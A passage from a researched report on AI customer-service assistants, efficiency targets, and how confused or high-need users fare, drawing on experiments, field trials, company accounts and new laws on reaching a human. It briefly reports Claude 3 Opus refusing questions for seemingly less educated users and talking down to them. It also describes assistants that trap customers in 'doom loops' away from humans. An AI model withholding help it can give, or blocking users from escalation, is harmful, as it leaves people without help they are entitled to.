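These were older models, and Llama 3-8B both rewrote some of the messages and classified the answers. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that advice changes when the wording does, and do not expect a given change in wording to always shift the advice in the same direction. Human experts seem to be more consistent. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that language models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or writing style was altered but the clinical content stayed the same.

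### How the conversation unfolds

Tomas's spelling is a smaller problem than the way his facts come out over ten messages, with the most important one in the seventh. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured how well models perform when they receive information gradually. The researchers took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and querying a database, and cut each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

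The models' average scores fell from 90% when they got the full instruction in one message to 65% when they got it in pieces over several messages. When they got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance. Splitting the instruction therefore lost very little information, and most of the drop came from delivering it gradually.

A score can fall in two ways. Suppose a model averages 60 on a task over ten attempts. It might score about 60 every time, which suggests a limit to what it can do, or it might alternate between 90 and 30, which suggests that it can do the task but often goes wrong. The researchers separated these cases with two measures:

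aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability, the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task, to about 50 points. Two customers who told the same story in the same order could get very different results. The gap was still around 30 points in the two models tested with randomness set to its minimum.

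The models tended to propose a full solution before they had the facts and then build on their own wrong answer. They also gave most weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in the middle, where Tomas mentions the second charge. On four of the tasks, adding a final message that restated everything raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when the full instruction came at the start. An assistant could produce such a summary itself, but it would have to detect when the user had finished.

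Newer models do only slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the same team retested current models and found an average relative loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming tasks.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users in this test were unusually passive. They did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas a real customer might say that the card is not the problem. The paper attributes the lost performance to the model misreading the user's intent, and rewriting the input to make that intent clear recovered much of the loss. But the simulated users also stayed on topic and always supplied every fact in the end, so the published figure probably understates the loss for a confused customer.

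#### Passive and impatient customers

Ng and colleagues simulated customers making complaints in four communication styles, which differed in assertiveness and friendliness. When customers were passive, the assistants were often passive too, and waited for information that the customers were not going to volunteer. Highly aggressive customers led the assistants to give in to pressure when another response would have been more suitable. If the same pattern holds on a real support desk, assistants will take less initiative with a customer who is confused but polite than with one who is angry.

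*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He et al., 2025) also used simulated customers but studied a different trait, impatience. As the title suggests, impatience makes an agent's work harder.

The kind of complaint also matters. Ng and colleagues scored how fairly the assistants handled each complaint, from 1 to 5. Disputed charges averaged 3.32, among the ten best of 184 categories, while failures to follow up on missing baggage came last at 2.50. The assistants did well when the remedy was obvious and badly when a case needed investigation or had already gone through several rounds. A double charge like Tomas's is one of the easier problems once the assistant has found it, but his earlier failed contact makes the case harder.

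However, those rounds happened only in the customer's story. No user in these experiments came back for a second conversation, and the assistant never had a stored memory of an earlier one. The experiments therefore did not test whether a record of Tomas's earlier chat would help the assistant find the second charge or lead it to treat him as a nuisance.

#### People who ask for medical advice

Even a capable model can fail to help a willing user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in one of ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked.

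The models' knowledge was evidently sufficient, but most of the benefit was lost somewhere between people describing the symptoms and reading the reply. The participants were ordinary members of the public, so poor results are not confined to users with some unusual difficulty.

### Less effort or less ability

A model may give some users worse answers because it puts in less effort when more would have helped, or because it could not have done better even with more effort. Efficiency targets act on effort, so how much we can learn about them from these experiments depends on which explanation is correct. Few of the experiments measured effort directly, but several included further tests that help to separate the two explanations.

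Claude 3 Opus's refusals are the clearest case of withheld effort. The model answered the same questions correctly for other users, and in one refusal it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The apparent purpose of the refusals was to avoid misleading a user who seemed ignorant, not to save computation. The wrong answers on TruthfulQA don't fit either explanation well, since choosing the wrong option takes as much work as choosing the right one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have led models to give less educated users answers they are likely to believe.

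Xu and colleagues told the models they tested to keep the medical content constant while adapting the language to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then left out about 8% less on the omission scale and Qwen3.6-Plus about 6% less, while GPT-5.4 barely improved and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse. This suggests that at least two of the models had been able to give fuller answers but hadn't made the effort. But the improvement is averaged over all the wordings, so it doesn't show whether the gap between high- and low-literacy users narrowed.

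Lack of effort is a poor explanation for failures in conversations that unfold gradually. The two reasoning models among the original fifteen, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others and got lost just as badly. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models later treated as if the user had stated them. In the training experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B learned to wait for the remaining facts, and its accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Its only examples of correct final answers were its own answers to complete instructions, so it already had the knowledge but lacked the habit of waiting until it knew enough.

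Models seem to lack a similar habit when handling complaints. When Ng and colleagues added a written procedure to the instructions, GPT-5's fairness score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 2.41 to 2.84, so the models could handle complaints better than they did by default. Conversation length was a poor guide to quality. GPT-5 averaged 10.3 turns and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 6.7, but their scores were nearly equal.

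The errors in the retail experiment suggest misunderstanding. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or address, in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. It left out or misstated requested information about equally often for both, at 15.5% and 16.2%. An agent simply doing less for one group would probably have skipped more actions for that group, but the difference in skipped actions was smaller, at 23.0% against 18.5%.

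Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, 24% to the agent and 11% to both. They did not break these figures down by dialect. The agent may share responsibility for some of the failures attributed to users, because a good agent notices when a request is ambiguous and asks about it. The agent asked a question in 56% of its turns with human users, but the study does not show whether it asked the right questions or asked one group less than the other.

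The errors on medical messages with typos seem to come from a weakness in the models rather than a judgement about the patient. Removing capital letters produced more wrong advice to stay at home than hesitant wording did, and there is no obvious reason for a model to deliberately give worse care to people who type in lower case. The worse results in Hindi also seem to reflect limited ability. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the models produced worse content in Hindi, and the judge was not simply marking the language down. The results of Zhou and colleagues fit either explanation. Larger models gave better answers, which would suggest that ability is the limit, but a model that matches the quality of a user's prompt may be able to write better than it does. Nobody has yet asked those models to answer as if a fluent writer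 had sent the request.

Testing whether an efficiency target widens any of these gaps would require an experiment that varies both the type of user and the target. Researchers would give the same model to ordinary and confused users, with and without a limit on turns or a score for speed. If the limit lowered the share of solved cases by 2 percentage points for ordinary users and 20 for confused ones, it would have widened the gap between them by 18 points.

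## What deployed customer-service systems show

Nobody seems to have published a field study in which a company varied an AI assistant's efficiency target and measured how much help users with different needs received. But several companies have introduced AI into their customer service at random or in stages, which lets researchers measure its effects. These trials compare AI with no AI, or a new system with an old one, while the targets stay the same. They can show whether faster service usually means less help, and a few separate the results by type of problem or conversation.

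### AI advice to human agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a firm that sells business software to small American companies. A program built on GPT-3, an early large language model, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The firm could train only a few agents at a time, so they gained access on different dates, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared how agents' results changed after they gained access with how results changed over the same period for agents without it.

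| Measure | Average before | Change with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chats resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Handle time | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Net Promoter Score | 80 | −0.1 (no meaningful change) |

The least skilled fifth of agents gained most, resolving 36% more chats an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the advice may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

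This firm judged agents partly by handle time, and managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The program also learned from past chats labelled with outcomes that included handle time. Despite this pressure for speed, chats became shorter without any measurable loss to the average customer. One possible reason is that the training gave extra weight to chats by the best agents, who ask more questions at the start and so waste less time solving the wrong problem. An assistant that learned this habit would be both faster and more useful to someone like Tomas.

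The study's closest measure of difficulty is how common each chat's topic was. Payroll, tax and account access made up half of all chats, and AI advice shortened these by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14% and those on the rarest tenth by 11%. But the researchers did not know which individual chats ended in a solution, so we cannot tell whether customers with rare problems got as much help in the shorter chats. The measure also misses customers who have common problems but struggle to explain them, as Tomas does with his double charge.

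Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a similar tool at Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents, chosen at random, a program that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% on average, did not measurably change, so there is no sign that the tool solved more problems. For the best-rated fifth of agents, it lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts.

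With the tool, customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies such as "yes". This saves time if the suggested diagnosis is right. But if the tool suggests that Tomas is writing about his declined card, he may well agree because he mentioned it first, and the agent may never hear about the second charge. Ni and colleagues did not test whether confused customers accepted wrong diagnoses more often than others.

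Another experiment, by Zhang and Narayandas, covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year, and reported separately on customers with repeat complaints. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents who received AI suggestions replied 22% faster and wrote more empathetic messages. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, while those with repeat complaints barely did. Many of the repeat complaints came from recurring faults, such as failed deliveries, that a better message could not fix.

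So customers who came back gained little from the tool, though nothing suggests it made them worse off. The measure was the tone of their messages, which is a poor guide to whether they got help. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), an analysis of 70,000 support conversations, warns that monitoring tone can fail to distinguish quietly satisfied customers from those quietly giving up.

### Assistants that answer customers themselves

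In all three studies, a person still wrote or approved every reply. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes a later trial at Alibaba in which an assistant answered customers directly. The trial involved 647 workers over 17 days in August 2024. The assistant handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats, and a worker supervised each conversation and could take over.

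On these standard problems, the assistant shortened chats by 16.8% and lowered ratings by 0.41 points. The share of customers who came back within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 5.2, but it was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. The assistant may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

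The researchers also sorted the assistant's chats into four groups by how they ended, and compared each group with similar chats that humans had handled throughout.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Change in repeat contacts (points) | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant finished alone | 35.0% | −0.6 | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the assistant | 44.1% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
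| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +6.0 | −0.93 |

Customers came back considerably more often in one of the four groups, which made up about a twelfth of the chats. But the average change in repeat contacts across all four groups, weighted by size, was only about 0.1 of a point, so the average alone would suggest that the assistant made no difference.

The 6 points probably overstate the harm. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the customer, the worker and the conversation, but they could not tell which customers in the comparison group would have become frustrated with an assistant. Customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems from the start, and some would have come back no matter who answered. A customer who is confused but polite might never trigger the frustration alarm, and that chat would then be counted among those the assistant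 finished alone.

In T-Tech's trial, described earlier, the trained assistant closed more conversations without a human than the old rule-based bot did, and fewer customers came back. According to *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the average conversation also fell from 15.1 messages to 7.9, and human staff spent 30% less time per customer. Customers asked for a human in almost the same share of conversations, 11.7% compared with 11.8%, which is another sign that the new assistant was not ending many conversations too soon.

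But an old bot with fixed scripts is easy to improve on. Such bots tend to be especially bad at helping people who don't describe their problem in the expected words, so even confused customers may have benefited from the change. The trial does not show how those customers would have fared with a human agent.

AI has also matched people in sales. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested a shopping assistant on 85 websites and ruled out that it performed more than 7% worse than human sales staff. The assistant cost 1.8% as much per conversation. Before the trial, the researchers set limits on how far returns, cancellations and complaints could rise, and the assistant stayed within them. Support operators could set similar limits alongside targets for handle time or containment. But a limit on total complaints would not protect a small group of customers, especially if they tend to leave without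 complaining.

### What an average can hide

As with Nubank's satisfaction score, these averages may reveal little about a small group. Let h be the share of users who are high-need, H the change in their repeat contacts, and O the change for everyone else. The overall change is then

D = (1 − h)O + hH.

In T-Tech's trial, the share of customers who came back within five days fell by 2.9 percentage points. If a tenth of customers were high-need, the same overall result could have come from any of these combinations.

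| Change for other users (points) | Change for high-need users (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −29 |
| −2 | −11 |
| −2.9 | −2.9 |
| −4 | +7 |
| −5 | +16 |

The new assistant could have greatly helped high-need users or left many more of them without a solution. The results in the first and last rows are unlikely because they require the two groups to respond very differently, but the published average does not rule them out. We can infer more from an average about a group when that group is large. If 40% of customers were high-need and everyone else's repeat-contact rate fell by 5 points, the high-need users' rate would have stayed about the same.

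A company that has run a trial like T-Tech's could settle part of this from its existing data. It could pick out customers who had contacted it several times before the trial, and compare those who got the new assistant with those who got the old one. T-Tech's trial had more than 17,500 conversations in each arm. If a tenth of them came from such customers, the margin of error on the change in repeat contacts would be a little over 3 points, or somewhat more because some customers appear several times, so a rise of 16 points would be obvious. Sorting customers by how long they talked during the trial would be less reliable, because the assistant affects how long they talk.

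Even a full breakdown would not show whether an efficiency target was responsible, because Alibaba and T-Tech changed many other things about their service at the same time.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Companies' own accounts are weaker evidence, because companies choose which figures to publish and rarely have a comparison group. Still, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, has publicly blamed lower-quality service on too much attention to cost.

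Klarna introduced its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, in early 2024. According to Customer Experience Dive, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average. Klarna later reported that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. It also claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). That last figure describes how much work the assistant took over, not how many customers it helped.

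In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began a pilot that let people work as support agents remotely and on demand, much as Uber drivers do. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* quotes Siemiatkowski promising customers that there would always be a human if they wanted one.

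Klarna mostly kept the assistant and added a new kind of human service, although many people took the change as a retreat from AI. The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries at the time of the pilot. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left. Siemiatkowski later said the change would not necessarily bring mass rehiring, according to ITPro. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, which also describes the company's plan to use people for "VIP" service and AI for easy questions.

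Siemiatkowski's remark links an efficiency target to worse service more directly than any of the trials do. But it doesn't show which customers got worse service, and Klarna's drop in repeat issues seems to contradict it. Both could be true if customers with unsolved problems stopped coming back, or if the assistant handled simple problems well and a smaller number of hard ones badly. Siemiatkowski was also promoting a new service staffed by people, which gave him a reason to stress the old one's faults.

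If Klarna offers human agents mainly to its most valuable customers, someone like Tomas may rarely get to talk to one. Promising a human agent to anyone who asks would help him more, provided he knows to ask.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse its plans more abruptly. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank dropped the cuts, apologised to the employees, and admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

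The number of calls a bot takes is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a company can do without. Callers the bot fails to help may ring again, and the cases left for staff may take longer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* cites a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which a voice assistant reduced complaints in some cases, but its failures to recognise speech increased demand for human agents. The dispute at Commonwealth Bank was about workload, however, and neither side published figures on whether callers with greater needs got less help.

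### Surveys and complaints

Surveys reach some people whom a company's records miss, including those who gave up. Gartner surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. In *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, Gibson (2026) reports that 87% thought access to a human was essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. Only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

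If customers act on that second answer, a bad assistant could have few repeat contacts, because the customers it fails will phone, write or go to a competitor. A company that counts repeat contacts only within its chat channel would then mistake the low count for success. But the survey measured what people expected to do, and people don't always do what they expect. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, while just 7%, or about 250 people, had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact.

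A survey by Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry, published in October 2026, asked internet users about AI customer service. According to 卡優新聞網's *AI客服滿意度僅42% 逾3成轉真人通話碰壁* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, 42% of users were satisfied, 35% found the service average and 23% were dissatisfied. When the AI could not solve their problem, 57% had been transferred to a human, while 36% had tried to transfer and failed. Correct and useful answers mattered to 67% of users, smooth communication and understanding to 52%, and speed to only 32%.

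The news report gives no sample size, so the precision of these figures is unknown. The survey probably missed people who rarely go online, who may need the most help with a chatbot. The results also cover several generations of technology, so some of the dissatisfaction is with older systems. Two-thirds of respondents had used bots that follow preset rules, while 40% had used one that could hold a conversation over several turns.

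The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints of all kinds in the first half of 2026, about 1% fewer than a year earlier. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service and other AI tools, but gives no number. Customers complained that they could not reach a human, that the AI gave them wrong information and that companies did not honour the AI's promises. A faulty smart lock left one woman locked out of her home with a six-month-old baby, and she could reach only an AI on the company's helpline. After about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith herself.

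Her case shows how badly things can go when an assistant can neither solve an urgent problem nor pass it on, but not how often this happens. More people now use AI customer service, so complaints about it would rise even if it were getting better. Complaints also tend to come from people with the time and confidence to make them, which many confused customers lack.

All three sources suggest that people care a great deal about reaching a human. None compares high-need users with others or examines whether efficiency targets caused bad experiences.

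### How automation may help high-need users

An assistant can answer immediately and at any hour. This matters most to people who would otherwise have to wait or call repeatedly, as many callers to the US Social Security phone line did. Someone who needs four attempts to understand an answer can make all four in one evening. But an immediate answer helps only when the assistant can do something about the problem, and the woman with the broken lock got an immediate answer from an assistant that could not.

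AI assistants do not become impatient the way people sometimes do. At Alibaba, workers who took over chats after the software had flagged a frustrated customer wrote fewer messages and offered less than in other chats they took over. It also seems plausible that customers are less embarrassed to repeat a question to a program than to a person, but the field trials did not measure this.

There is some encouraging evidence about older people, an obvious group to worry about. *Helping the Helper* (2026) tested whether a language model could help older adults explain their technology problems. In the study, 34 people aged 63 to 91 rated follow-up questions and solutions that the model had written. They mostly felt able to answer the questions. They felt able to follow the solution in about 82% of responses and answered "maybe" in another 13%. The group was small and mostly had good English, and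 its members judged only whether they could follow the advice, which is easier than using it to fix a device.

Another advantage is that AI assistants can serve customers in many languages. Klarna's works in more than 35, and few companies could staff all of those around the clock. Models give worse answers in some languages, as the experiments described earlier showed, but a customer who would otherwise struggle in a foreign language may still be better off.

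The best field evidence for this side of the argument concerns Alibaba customers who never spoke to the assistant. The assistant took on standard problems, while workers continued to handle all the non-standard ones, about 94% of chats. Ratings on the non-standard chats rose by 0.09 points, the chats became 1.8% shorter, and workers switched away from them less often to attend to other customers. Repeat contacts did not change, so it is uncertain whether more of these customers got their problems solved, but they seem to have received more attention.

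This benefit depends on what the company does with the time it saves. Alibaba's workers handled about as many chats at once as before, counting the ones they supervised, so they could give more attention to the chats that needed it. If a company cuts staff in proportion to the number of chats its assistant takes over, each remaining worker will have as many cases as before, and a larger share of those cases will be hard.

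## When the assistant passes a user to a human

Staff can give a hard case more attention only if it reaches them. An assistant often has to decide partway through a conversation whether to carry on or hand the user to a person, and the operator's targets can influence that decision as they can influence the length of a reply.

### Carrying on or handing over

An assistant may hand a user to a human because it lacks a routine, data or confidence, as at Nubank, or because the user asks for a human or seems frustrated.

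If the assistant passes Irene to a human too early, she waits in a queue for a refund that the assistant could have issued in seconds. The operator pays for a conversation with a human, and everyone behind Irene waits longer. If the assistant keeps Tomas too long, he writes more messages about the wrong subject and may give up before a person sees his case.

Suppose that solving a problem is worth $40 to the operator, that a human costs $8 and always succeeds, that the assistant's running costs are negligible, and that users leave for good if the assistant fails them. Handing a user over is then worth $32, and carrying on is worth $40p, where p is the assistant's chance of solving the problem. The operator does better by handing the user over whenever p is below 80%.

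A containment target makes managers act as though each handoff cost more. If the extra cost is $20, handing a user over is worth only $12 to them, and they will want the assistant to hand over only users whose p is below 30%. Irene, at 95%, stays with the assistant with or without the target. If Tomas's chance is 50%, he would go to a human and get his refund without the target, but the target keeps him with the assistant, where he has a 50% chance of getting no refund. The target changes the outcome only for users whose chance is between 30% and 80%. Few plain requests fall in that range, so most of the harm falls on high-need users. Users below 30% still reach a human unless the extra cost rises to $32, when nobody does.

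Counting silence as success has a similar effect. If five in six of the users the assistant fails leave silently and are counted as solved, the operator will measure a success rate of 92% on cases like Tomas's. That is above the 80% threshold, so even an operator with no containment target would see no reason to hand him over.

Some pressure against handoffs may be justified, because each unnecessary one takes up staff who could be helping someone like Tomas. The $8 in the example covers the staff's time but not the longer wait for other users. If that wait costs $3, a penalty of $3 is sensible and $20 is far too high. People may overreact even to a reasonable penalty, as participants did in the online call-centre experiment described earlier.

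The operator also has to estimate p, and its estimates are likely to be worst for users the assistant has misunderstood. The assistant may be confident in its answer about Tomas's declined card, so a trigger based on low confidence would not go off. He may also never get angry or ask for a person, either of which could prompt a handoff. Late handoffs can therefore happen even without an efficiency target.

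How well a handoff works also depends on how much of the conversation the employee receives. If none of it arrives, Tomas has to start again, probably with the declined card. A full transcript saves him from repeating himself but takes the employee time to read. A one-sentence summary, stating that the company charged him twice for March and told him two weeks ago to wait, would let the employee issue the refund almost at once. But an assistant that has misunderstood Tomas may write only that a shop declined his card, and the employee will then start on the wrong problem. Sending both the summary and the transcript, and asking Tomas to confirm the summary, would reduce that risk. High-need users usually have the longest stories to repeat, so a careless handoff can hurt them most.

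### A first tier that cannot grant refunds

Some companies may benefit from making it hard to reach someone with the authority to help. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models companies that handle complaints in tiers. First-tier agents can pay only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to take the claim to a manager, and the time and annoyance of doing so are the customer's "hassle cost".

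*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a plain-language account of the research, describes a call centre whose agents could offer only a replacement or information about an order. They told callers who insisted on a refund to ring the US headquarters during business hours. The company saved money whenever a caller decided this was too much trouble.

According to Dukes (2016), in *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, an abstract of an earlier version, the best structure is the one that pays out least while still honouring legitimate complaints. A simplified version of the argument shows how tiers can achieve this. Let v be the value of a claim, L the most that the first tier can offer, q the chance that a manager will approve the full claim, and c the customer's hassle cost. If customers keep L whatever the manager decides, they escalate only when

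q(v − L) > c.

Suppose the double charge is $45 and the first tier can offer a credit of $10. A manager always approves an honest claim, so escalating gets an honest customer $35 more than the credit. Irene has a hassle cost of $15, so she escalates and gets the full refund. Tomas would have to explain everything again, which raises his hassle cost to $40, so he takes the credit and the company keeps $35 that it owes him. A dishonest customer with the same $15 hassle cost as Irene and a 30% chance of fooling the manager would expect to gain only $10.50 by escalating, so he takes the credit too.

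The best argument for having tiers is that they deter dishonest customers. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the research, more hassle makes customers less likely to escalate minor claims and also reduces illegitimate claims. If first-tier agents could pay every claim in full, the company might lose a lot to fraud and raise its prices. But hassle is a poor test of honesty. In the example, a dishonest customer with a hassle cost of $5 would escalate, while Tomas would not.

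*Why is customer service so bad?* adds that dealing with customer service may be more of a hassle for women, African Americans and Latinos, and that customers are less likely to escalate when the hassle is greater. It is plausibly more of a hassle for confused users too, since explaining the problem is what they find hardest.

The model assumes that customers weigh the likely gain from escalating against the trouble. Tiers are profitable only if the company saves more on refunds than it loses in future business. If giving up makes Tomas 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the company loses money on average when his future business is worth more than $175 in profit. Competition makes such losses more likely. According to RetailWire, Zhu thinks that businesses fighting for market share often prioritize customer service, and that even Amazon's service would decline if it had less competition.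 Tiers stop screening people out if the first tier can pay valid claims itself, as an assistant with a refund tool could.

Nobody knows how many companies profit from hassle in this way. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, Dukes and Zhu relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries. Their model shows that hassle can be profitable, but not that any particular company imposes it on purpose.

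AI makes an unhelpful first tier of customer support much cheaper to run. A call centre has to pay its agents while they tell callers what they cannot do, but an assistant can have the same conversation for a few cents. A company can also create such a tier by accident, if it gives its assistant a target for handling conversations without a human but no tool for issuing refunds.

### Laws on reaching a person

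Starting January 1, 2027, a California law called AB 1609 will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to try to connect customers with a human quickly, according to *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops* (Farrington, 2026).

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) requires companies to let customers ask for a human during business hours through a simple command, menu choice or spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

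Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, so one customer's 40-minute wait would not prove a violation. The law exempts credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and telecommunications services that comply with the state's existing rules for them. Tomas's phone company might therefore be exempt.

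New York City proposed a broader rule on October 20, 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that Samuel Levine, who heads the city's consumer agency, accused companies of using technology to ignore complaints and "stymie refunds". Dukes and Zhu modelled similar behavior. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments the agency received, and that companies would then have a transition period.

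*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail on the proposal, which covers old phone menus as well as AI. If a business offers no way to reach a person, the city would presume that the business is breaking the rule unless it shows otherwise. A single step, such as pressing 0, should put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could choose from seven alternatives, including a contact form and a callback.

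| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Any that do business in the city |
| Waiting time | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or offer an appointment | No fixed limit, but help must be reasonable and timely |
| Repeated irrelevant answers | No rule | A deceptive and unconscionable practice, if unreasonable |
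| Fines | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each later violation |

The New York proposal would probably help Tomas more. California's 15-minute limit starts when a customer asks for a human, which he may not think to do. An assistant that kept explaining declined cards to him could break New York's rule even if he never asked for a human.

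California's law also does not require the human to have the power to solve the problem. A company could connect Tomas within 15 minutes to someone who can only offer him the $10 credit. But the one-hour limit on total waiting includes time spent in escalation queues, so the law should at least reduce the hassle of taking a claim further.

Some users only need to leave a message. Brinsa quotes a public comment from a pharmacy customer who would have been happy with voicemail but had to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. New York's list of alternatives includes leaving a message, though a business could pick another option.

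Whether the fines deter companies will depend on how the authorities count violations. At $8 a conversation, New York's $3,500 fine would pay for about 440 conversations with a human, and California's $10,000 fine for 1,250. If each mistreated customer counts as a violation, breaking the rules will cost far more than complying. But if a company's whole practice counts as one violation, a large company could save more by avoiding handoffs than it would pay in fines.

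Farrington notes that Maine and Utah require businesses to disclose their use of chatbots in some cases, but no state bans AI customer service. In 2025, two US senators proposed a bill that would require call-centre agents to disclose their location or whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) described such federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

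### The case from consumer finance

Protect Borrowers, which campaigns for people with debts, reports in *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) that New York City cited new research about borrowers from the group and from Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy.

Protect Borrowers (2026) had raised the same problem in March, when it wrote to urge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, to supervise Bilt more closely. The letter followed reports of widespread breakdowns with Bilt's new credit cards. Borrowers alleged that the company's AI customer service had sent them into "doom-loops", detours and dead ends. These complaints do not show whether confused borrowers fared worse than others, or whether a containment target was responsible.

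The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) explains that companies introduced chatbots largely to reduce the cost of human agents. It also warns that a deficient chatbot that keeps customers from reaching a person could lead to violations of the law and worse service.

### Objections to fixed waiting times

California's bill was originally much stricter. In January the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced a five-minute limit. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), that such limits were too rigid and that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals.

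The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of business groups against the bill. In April, CalChamber (2026) called the bill's requirements infeasible and predicted massive costs. The coalition warned that artificial time limits would rush agents, cause mistakes and compromise data security (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1609 (Zbur)*, 2026).

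A fixed limit is harder to meet when demand swings. Suppose a company has ten agents who each spend ten minutes on a call, so they can handle 60 calls an hour. A billing fault then leads 90 customers an hour to ask for a human. After an hour, 30 people are waiting, and the next caller will wait half an hour. The company would need 12 agents to keep that wait to 15 minutes, and 14 to keep it to five.

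Legislators addressed much of this problem by raising the limit to 15 minutes, requiring only a good-faith effort and letting companies offer appointments, so the company in the example could book its overflow for later. The enacted law also excuses failures caused by emergencies or unforeseen circumstances. It does not require companies without a phone line to start one, and it exempts services with a free option, which deals with two more of the coalition's complaints. CalChamber (2026) still opposed the bill in June, after some of these changes, because of its costs and possible harm to service.

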